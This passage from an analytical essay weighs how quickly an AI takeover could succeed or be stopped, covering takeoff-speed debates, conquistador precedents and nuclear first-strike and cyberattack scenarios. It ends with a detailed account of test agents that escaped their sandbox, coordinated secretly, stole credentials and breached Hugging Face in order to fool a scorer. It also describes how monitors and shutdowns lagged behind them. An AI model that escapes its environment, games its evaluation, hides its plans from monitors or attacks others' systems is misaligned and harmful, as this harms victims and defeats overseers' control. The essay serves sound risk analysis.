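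Much of this would take time, and some of it would be visible. Karnofsky argues that opponents might still be unable to win, because they would face the skilled effort of a whole population of AI copies. His argument assumes that the copies share a goal and can coordinate before anyone interrupts them. It is weakest at the start, when all the copies run on chips that belong to somebody else. A company that discovered the plan in the first week could still switch them off, if it was willing to stop using them.

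Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why people might not be willing. He describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, they train AI systems to meet targets that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. The systems get very good at meeting these targets, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they want, even though nobody is attempting a takeover.

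His second failure is closer to a power grab. Training can produce systems that seek influence, because influence is useful for almost any task. These systems behave well as long as that gains them influence, and the economy comes to rely on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts some of them. They stop cooperating, the disruption spreads to other systems, and people can't restore order without the machines that are failing. The collapse may be fast, but it follows years of visibly growing dependence.

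Christiano expects that many people would understand the danger during those years. Without a clear warning, they might still do little about it, because reducing the dependence would be expensive and nobody could say exactly how large the risk was. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more. This is a plausible account of how a visible risk could go unaddressed, but he gives no timetable, and the account requires systems from many different companies to fail together, which systems with different training might not do.

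### Whether one project could pull ahead gradually

A slow takeover attempt has to survive competition from other AI projects, which also keep improving. Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could still pull far enough ahead to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's expectation of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project would gain that ability at 30% or more.

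Kokotajlo's benchmark was a technological lead of 30 years. He thought that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about 4 months should be. Technology companies often have leads of that size. He then argued that an AI company could keep its lead for several years by living on investors' money and keeping its discoveries secret. Spies wouldn't necessarily close the gap, since the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

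In early 2021 he withdrew the claim about keeping the lead. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas, or 3 years, ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster, rivals can make up those 300 ideas in less than 4 months, and the leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead to have a 3-year lead.

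Whether the leader can build up such a lead depends on where its ideas come from. If every project relies only on its own discoveries, the projects are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from a source its rivals share, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He told a reader that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

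The 30-year benchmark also has problems, although Kokotajlo still stands by it. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on fuel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. The reader also pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, but the invasion ended in political defeat.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did roughly 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagines the company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, usually after its own AI has taken over the company, and he thinks people are wrong to picture a war between the two. His mistake therefore weakens Cotra's sequence much less than it weakens his own original argument. The agents in her account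 don't have to outgrow the rest of the world, because they gain control of institutions that are already powerful.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century as evidence that a small party can take over a much larger one.

| Conquest | Length | How it went |
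|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec Empire | About 2 years (1519–1521) | Lands with some 500 men and takes the emperor hostage. Has to fight his way out of the capital in 1520 with heavy losses, then returns with a huge army of local allies. |
| Francisco Pizarro, Inca Empire | 40 years (1532–1572) | Arrives with 168 soldiers and captures the emperor at their first meeting. The Spanish then rule through puppets and put down rebellions for decades. |
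| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean ports | About 7 years (1506–1513) | Seizes strategic ports for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes have more cannons than he does. |

None of the three conquests had a hidden phase in the usual sense. The Aztec and Inca rulers had many times more soldiers than the Spaniards and knew of their arrival, but misjudged their intentions and let them come close. Kokotajlo credits the conquerors with somewhat better technology and greater cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next fight, so he never has to be stronger than everyone else at once.

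The length of a conquest depends on when you count it as finished. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage almost immediately and was giving orders through him within months. But Manco Inca, one of the later puppet rulers, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his rebellion failed, so the outcome was arguably still open. The Aztecs came close to destroying Cortés more than a year after he landed. In both cases the defenders had real opportunities to stop the conquest after the danger was obvious.

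Matthew Barnett, among others, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that he exploited. Kokotajlo replied that losing nine-tenths of the population would only reduce odds of 10,000 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, and that Afonso had no help from plague. Barnett answered that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than the death toll suggests. He also pointed out that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports. Kokotajlo at first restricted his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the restriction after reading three history books. Barnett seems right that counting survivors overstates how well they could fight. Afonso's success shows that disease isn't always necessary, but he was trying to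 conquer less than Pizarro was.

The conquerors also look less outnumbered once their local allies are counted. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. This fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover as diplomacy, but it means an AI system would need human groups or other AI systems that expected to gain from its victory. A reader of the talk added that the Spaniards at first governed through local elites and existing tribute systems. Direct control took far longer, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

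When asked after his talk how many similar expeditions had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. He doesn't think he picked only successful expeditions, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But three related conquests from one period are a small sample, and he says they prove nothing about AI.

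The comparison also leaves out one feature of the AI case that would make a takeover harder and another that would make it easier. Developers can test an AI system for months and own the computers it runs on, while the Aztecs could not study the Spaniards before they landed. But in Cotra's last step, governments would have to switch off systems they need in order to function, and the Aztec economy did not depend on Spanish labour.

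## The view that rivals would have time to respond

Other researchers think a takeover attempt would probably fail because it would be too slow or too visible. In the strongest version of their case, no AI system gets far ahead of the rest, so the attacker faces rivals with nearly the same abilities. Armies, banks and power companies also adopt AI slowly, so people have time to object before these institutions hand it control. Several states have nuclear weapons, which the attacker would have to disable at almost the same time. Preparing to do that could take years of building, some of it in plain view.

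### Weaker systems arrive first

Christiano made the first part of this case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. A worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one, so before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI system, somebody will probably have a slightly less intelligent one. Christiano thinks the lesser system would be almost as useful, including to armies. He expects AI that could raise economic growth to perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably with years between them. On this view, by the time any system could take over the world, governments would have been dealing with alarming AI for some time, and many would have powerful systems of their own.

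Christiano's main evidence is that technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, although he names nuclear weapons as a big exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it treats the question as open. Christiano thinks the best argument against him is that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. He finds the comparison weak because AI developers select for usefulness and evolution did not. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

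Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but doubts that they will give much warning. He argues that a system that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because it expects to be caught. A system that is very confident of hiding everything might arrive only two hours later, and it will strike. Developers would see a sudden change in behaviour even though the systems' abilities had grown smoothly.

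This argument assumes that AI systems can judge how well hidden they are. The agents that OpenAI's security staff quickly shut down did not hold back in this way. Christiano's view depends on this kind of warning from weak systems that misjudge their chances.

People might also ignore the warnings. Christiano wrote that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges. Yudkowsky replied during the Covid pandemic that governments had not hurried their drug regulators or rushed to build more vaccine factories, even though the disease spread in fairly predictable waves.

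Christiano's essay is about when abilities arrive, and it doesn't estimate how long a takeover would take or how soon rivals would detect one. Years of general alarm would not give rivals more time to detect and stop any particular attempt, but governments could use those years to prepare a faster response. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how people could see the danger growing for years and still lose control.

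### Slow adoption and resilience

Even if new abilities arrive quickly, organisations may take a long time to use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people must then rearrange their work around the products. Electric motors barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned entire buildings around production lines.

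Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero learned its games in hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trials and improvements because developers could not safely expand road trials any faster.

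If armies and governments are this cautious, the slow takeovers in Cotra's account and *AI 2027* become less likely, since both require institutions to hand control to AI within a few years. But Cotra's sequence starts inside an AI company, where people have strong reasons to adopt new models immediately.

Slow adoption also gives no protection against an attacker who breaks in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about deliberate misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.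 Defenders caught up by using automated testing, better browsers and operating systems, and rewards for people who reported security flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the period of imbalance brief, but defenders could learn from the attacks in that period because they survived them. Against a takeover, resilience helps only if it stops the attempt or slows it before it becomes irreversible. They also say that governments have invested too little in resilience, leaving many schools, hospitals and power grids poorly defended. Organisations that take decades to adopt useful AI may be as slow to adopt AI that protects them.

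AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Part of the disagreement is about which futures to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and describe what they see as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could accept their median and still worry about a one-in-ten chance of much faster progress.

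### Why a small lead may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build human-level AI could dominate the others. People who favour a race seem to assume that AI at some level would defeat AI at any lower level, even the one just below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may instead have to be far ahead, with AI at level 30, say, while its competitors are at level 15. Military strength may depend mainly on the number of weapons a state has, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

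Competitors can also keep the lead small by training their own models on the leader's outputs or stealing the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise the companies to level four or five. A state that was falling behind might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

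However, a fixed lead in time still becomes a larger lead in ability when progress speeds up, as in Bostrom's example of two projects. As a rule,

*lead in ability = the leader's rate of progress × the delay in copying.*

Spying may stop protecting rivals when they most need it. As an invented example, suppose rivals steal the leader's work and always have what the leader had three months ago. If the leader gains one level a month, it is three levels ahead. If AI starts to speed up AI research and the leader gains five levels a month, it is 15 levels ahead, even though rivals steal as quickly as before. To stay within three levels, they would have to cut the delay to about 18 days.

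Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such an acceleration would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about an AI system acting on its own, because the system could do that only if people lost control of it. They also don't estimate how long competitors would take to steal a model and use it, or how long a leader would need to gain control of other countries using better AI.

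### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

Nuclear weapons are the most concrete obstacle to a quick takeover. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed them in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. A state with one can resist much stronger opponents on matters it cares about enough. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up anything Russia considers vital.

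An attacker could try to remove this capability in three ways. It could destroy all the weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Or it could build missile defences that stop whatever the other side launches.

To destroy all the weapons, an attacker would have to find all the submarines, which can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers have to listen for them, but submarines are designed to be quiet, and waves and shipping make the ocean noisy. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals, but Winter-Levy thinks physics limits how much this would help. States can also confuse the search, for instance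 by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

Missile launchers on trucks are probably easier to find. States already have photographs of them from military parades and more satellite images than human analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching those images. But crews can move the launchers at night or under cloud, and hide them under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. They can also build decoys, which give the attacker more targets and make it harder to tell which are real.

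Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that even a 95% effective first strike would be a huge gamble. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. The attacker would have only about a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99% chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each one.

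The attacks also have to happen at nearly the same moment. An attacker that sank one submarine a week would reveal itself with the first sinking, and the other nine could still fire. To avoid retaliation, it would have to sink the rest before they could receive an order and launch.

### Years of construction or one cyberattack

Much of the equipment for a disarming strike would take years to build. An attacker might have to fill the oceans with sensors or build an enormous missile-defence system, and other states could see it happening. Winter-Levy expects this to give them more time to develop countermeasures. Armed forces also need time to test new technology, change their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps. Even then, nobody can test a first strike on the real target, so the attacker would have to trust that the steps would all work together the first time.

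Software could improve much faster and with fewer visible signs. If one state's AI became far better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals the state already collects, other states might not know that their launchers had become easy to find. Such a plan could stay hidden until the state launched its missiles.

The interview presents a cyberattack on command networks as perhaps the most plausible route. Leaders in a bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but the digital connections to their weapons may still be vulnerable. The attacker needs no new factories or ships, and could install malicious code long beforehand and activate it everywhere at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised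 its systems.

An attacker can't test a full cyberattack on the real networks, and if the attack fails, the missiles and warheads remain intact. States could also arrange for retaliation to go ahead without orders from their leaders. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think something similar might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such arrangements would make a cyberattack less useful but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

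### Whether an AI system would be deterred

Some of the obstacles that Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe are political. A president would have to trust an AI system's claim to have found every enemy weapon enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Public opinion and moral objections might also hold leaders back. These obstacles apply to states and to people who direct AI, but an AI system acting on its own would not answer to a public, and it would not need to persuade a president if it controlled the means of attack.

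The threat of retaliation might not deter an AI system either. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that deterrence requires an adversary that notices threats, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour. They think sanctions, prosecution and even military force may have little effect on an AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. Retaliation also needs a target. If the system's copies run in commercial data centres in 20 countries, a state that tried to bomb them all would be attacking uninvolved countries, some of them nuclear-armed.

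Until an AI system has its own industry, though, it has reason to avoid a nuclear war. It needs power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, and a war could destroy all of these even if nobody was targeting the AI. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter it early in a takeover but stop doing so once it has its own industry.

The system might also try to avoid blame. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who was behind a cyberattack or an engineered disease that spreads long before anyone falls ill. A state that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to threaten, and might retaliate against an innocent rival.

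Deterrence helps even less against a power grab inside a nuclear state. An AI system that gained control of the government, or a chief executive who did so with AI's help, could take over the state's nuclear arsenal without having to defeat it. Officers who opposed the grab could hardly bomb their own capital. Other countries' weapons would still limit what the new rulers could do abroad, so a quick national takeover might be followed by a much slower attempt at a global one.

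### Defences are also slow to change

Even if an attacker needs years, defenders may need longer to respond. Generous and colleagues point out that construction formally began in 2020 on the first Columbia-class submarine, America's next generation of missile submarine, and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Military planners have relied on their own programmes to keep pace with the science available to opponents, but AI could speed up the science much more than the programmes. If a new method made submarines detectable within two years and a replacement took 11, the defender could be vulnerable for nine years.

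Generous and colleagues cite the prediction of protein shapes as evidence of how suddenly AI can speed up science. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. But AlphaFold worked from existing data, so it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could install sensors throughout an ocean. It is more relevant to finding launchers in satellite images or flaws in software, where the attacker may not need to build anything.

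Some defences take less time than building a submarine. Crews could put up netting, build decoys or drive their launchers faster. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, although they admit that this could start an arms race. Such measures could greatly shorten the period of vulnerability if the defender knew it was vulnerable, but an attacker that improves only its software may give no sign that new defences are needed.

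Winter-Levy says the critical question is how fast AI progresses relative to adaptation, and expects dangerous periods whenever adaptation falls behind. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge this, and compare it to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is to succeed. The known properties of seawater and submarine noise are better evidence that a disarming strike would be difficult, but they have no bearing on whether an AI system could break into a command network.

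### Five questions that divide the three views

People disagree about whether an AI takeover would succeed within days, take months or years, or fail because rivals stop it. Their disagreement depends on five questions, and the answer to one can outweigh the answer to another. For example, an AI system that breaks into networks within hours could still fail if it then needs two years to gain physical force and rivals can see it doing so.

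1. How quickly can an AI system break into the computers it needs? If a takeover is to finish within days, intrusion has to be very fast or the AI must have done it secretly in advance. In Cotra's slower sequence, the AI already works inside the company that built it. People who expect rivals to cope think that important systems are isolated, or that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses.
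2. How long does it take to detect the attempt? People who expect a sudden takeover think nobody will notice before the final attack. Those who expect a slower success think that the AI will tamper with the evidence or that people will misread it. The case for a successful response relies on signs that are hard to hide, such as construction and large purchases.
3. How long does it take to gain physical force? The estimates range from days, with new technology, through a few years, if governments hand over control, to decades, if they adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity.
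4. How long do people take to get from knowing about the attempt to stopping it? This hardly matters if the attempt is over in a day. It matters most if it lasts for months, since opponents could then have enough time and waste it.
5. Do rival AI systems shorten the response? They might find and counter an attack faster than people could. But they might also share the attacker's weaknesses, arrive too late, or join it.

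## How fast AI agents break into systems: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, information about how quickly AI agents could break into other people's computers came mostly from forecasts and staged tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, all without being told to. They extracted the first secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers just over three days after reaching the internet, and about a day later they had administrative access to several of its clusters (groups of computers that run as one system).

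Three accounts of the attack overlap enough that some details can be cross-checked. OpenAI's technical report dates many of the events to the minute and describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face published a short disclosure within days and a detailed timeline later. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did this work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. All times below are in UTC.

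### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access and meant them to work separately. But some of the tasks seem to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on a server that OpenAI had provided only to supply software, and about 1,200 of them eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

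All but the last of the times in this table come from OpenAI's report. The last comes from Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Time | What the agents gained | Time since reaching the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Internet access, which they had lost two days earlier | – |
| 9 July, 08:30 | The ability to run code on an outside computer | 1 day 8 hours |
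| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 working user credentials for Hugging Face | 2 days 10 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The first secrets from a Hugging Face server | 3 days 5 hours |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on a Hugging Face server | 3 days 16 hours |
| Early 12 July | Administrative access across several clusters | About 4 days |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Hugging Face's private source code | 5 days 1 hour |
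| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 5 days 14 hours |

The agents turned to Hugging Face after the first day or so. At about 08:00 on 9 July, one agent came across a restricted dataset there that it thought might be useful, and asked the others whether anyone had credentials. From then on, the agents took about 26 hours to find working credentials, then 19 to extract the first secrets, 11 and a half to run their own commands, and under 13 to go from one server to administrative access across clusters. These steps took less than three days in total, though in one cluster the agents could at first see everything but change nothing.

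The agents' pace varied widely from day to day. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts. The agents took 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they averaged one every 11 seconds over the whole day. By 13 July the count had fallen to 1,130.

The jump on 11 July came partly from recruitment. The agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after extracting the first secrets. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90%, and about 700 took part in all. A criminal gang could hardly recruit several hundred trained people that quickly. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run.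 But 700 agents did not work 700 times as fast as one, because they duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and argued about who was in charge of what.

These times therefore describe a large group of agents that were free to share everything they learned. They are a weaker guide to how fast a single agent would be, or a few copies trying to use too little computing power for anyone to notice. Hugging Face is also only one target, and a company that processes files from the public is easier to reach than an isolated military network.

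### Hugging Face detected the attack within about two days

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but gave no day or hour. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost their access on Monday 13 July. If Hugging Face also detected them that Monday, it did so between 43 and 58 hours after the first secrets left its server. The range is measured to the start of Monday at the low end and to the last recorded action at the high end. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's later estimate that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside.

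Nearly all of the time Hugging Face took to respond therefore passed before it detected the intruders. It seems to have shut them out within hours of finding them. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

By then the attack had already lost most of its strength for another reason. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents still collected database passwords and dozens of keys to other companies' services about 15 hours after the mass stop, and the source code after 23 hours. Hugging Face cut them off more than a day after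 the mass stop. Hugging Face's success in stopping the attack is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody knows what several hundred more agents would have done with the extra day.

Hugging Face also defended its servers without identifying the attacker. Its 16 July disclosure says it did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It didn't need to know, because it controlled the servers the agents had broken into and could lock anyone out of them. But it couldn't reach the computers the agents ran on. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs continued, and within a week agents in them had broken much further into OpenAI itself. A defender can protect its own systems without attribution, but the attacker remains free to try elsewhere.

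### OpenAI had signs for more than six weeks

OpenAI was in a better position to stop the agents because it owned the computers they ran on and could switch them off. Its staff had also seen the agents misbehave three times before.

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that its task did not allow. The work continued, and the first secrets left Hugging Face about 45 days later.

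On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call judged that a known test was behaving strangely and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had detected the behaviour and attributed it correctly, but then made the wrong decision, as the committee does in *AI 2027*. Unlike the committee, the staff weren't voting, trying to keep ahead of a rival or arguing about the fate of the world.

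The third sign came late on 4 July, when the agents used the software server so heavily that it failed. Responders opened a security incident the next evening and discovered that agents had held administrator control of the server for nine days. This time OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and paused its cyber tests until 7 July. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how much the agents' messages to one another mattered, so they fixed the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

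The delay probably also gave the agents more practice at probing beyond their permitted limits. The research model that drove most of the attack had been in training while its agents had unintended access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that agents in one of the training runs behind this model probed beyond those limits more often as training went on, and that some of this behaviour had earned them rewards. If OpenAI had ended the access in May, the agents might have been less practised in July.

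The exposed time therefore began on 26 May at the latest, and someone at OpenAI noticed the first sign immediately. The alert that led the company to stop the runs came 54 days later.

### The five and a half hours after the final alert

That alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, eight days and seven hours after the first secrets left Hugging Face and six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out. It was about agents in new test runs, which were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems rather than Hugging Face's. One group, running on a different model from those in the first attack, found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software server.

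| Time on 19 July | What happened | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises the alert. | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the same security tool. | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | They gain full control of the machine underneath the software server. | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | They create a new administrator account. | 4 h 45 min |
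| 17:00 | They control test servers that other agents are connecting to. | 4 h 57 min |
| 17:34 | They solve a hacking problem from the test. | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs. | 5 h 34 min |

Five and a half hours on a Sunday was fast compared with the six weeks before, but the agents were much quicker than the people at OpenAI. In that time, the agents gained the kind of access a takeover attempt would need. The 956 secrets matter most because a password remains useful after the agent that stole it has stopped, so the defender has to replace every one to be safe.

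The clean-up continued after the runs were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 lasted about eight hours.

Later the same day, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI made the connection. The two companies then compared records and found the same OpenAI server name and the same outside account in both. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected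 OpenAI's data.

OpenAI attributed the attack 12 to 36 hours after the alert, but about nine days after the first secrets were stolen. It might have needed longer if the victim had not also been investigating, or if the agents had not left the credentials where responders could find them.

OpenAI then had to find and stop every version of the research model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version, which had been running with little traffic. This was ten days after the alert, even though the model was on OpenAI's own computers, the whole company was mobilised, and there was no sign that the model was trying to keep itself running. The case gives some idea of how long copies can keep running after a shutdown is ordered. An AI system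 that tried to preserve a copy of itself would presumably make the search harder.

### How much sooner an alarm could have sounded

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of rule-breaking. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first theft of secrets, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. That is five hours before the agents found working credentials for Hugging Face and more than nine days before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

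OpenAI already used a similar monitoring system before the attack, mainly to watch agents that write code for its staff. It extended the coverage to research and testing afterward. It had not switched this monitoring off for the ExploitGym test, but it had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

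A day's warning would have been enough only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover whether anyone would have. Staff had reacted to earlier signs by letting the work continue or repairing one server. Under a new OpenAI rule, teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents had read the 956 secrets. The rule could save more time than the better monitor, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often staff will follow it when alerts are frequent and mostly harmless.

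The estimate also comes from looking back at agents whose reasoning was unusually easy to read. They wrote openly about cheating and made no apparent effort to disguise their thoughts. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will do worse against a system that has learned to leave its plans out of that reasoning.

### The agents wanted better test scores

None of the agents appears to have been trying to gain power. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. The investigators used software to classify 100 agents that had joined in the busiest hour. It listed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30, but the two motives are hard to separate.

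The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed but didn't submit them, believing that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. The earlier chess comparison, in which a superior player foresees every reply, doesn't fit these agents, because they were fast and skilful but badly mistaken about their situation.

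This motive made the attack slower and milder in some ways than a deliberate attempt to take control would be. An attacker that wanted control would probably choose its targets sooner and keep what it took, whereas one of the leading coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing about the scorer. Some agents also held back. One had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation.

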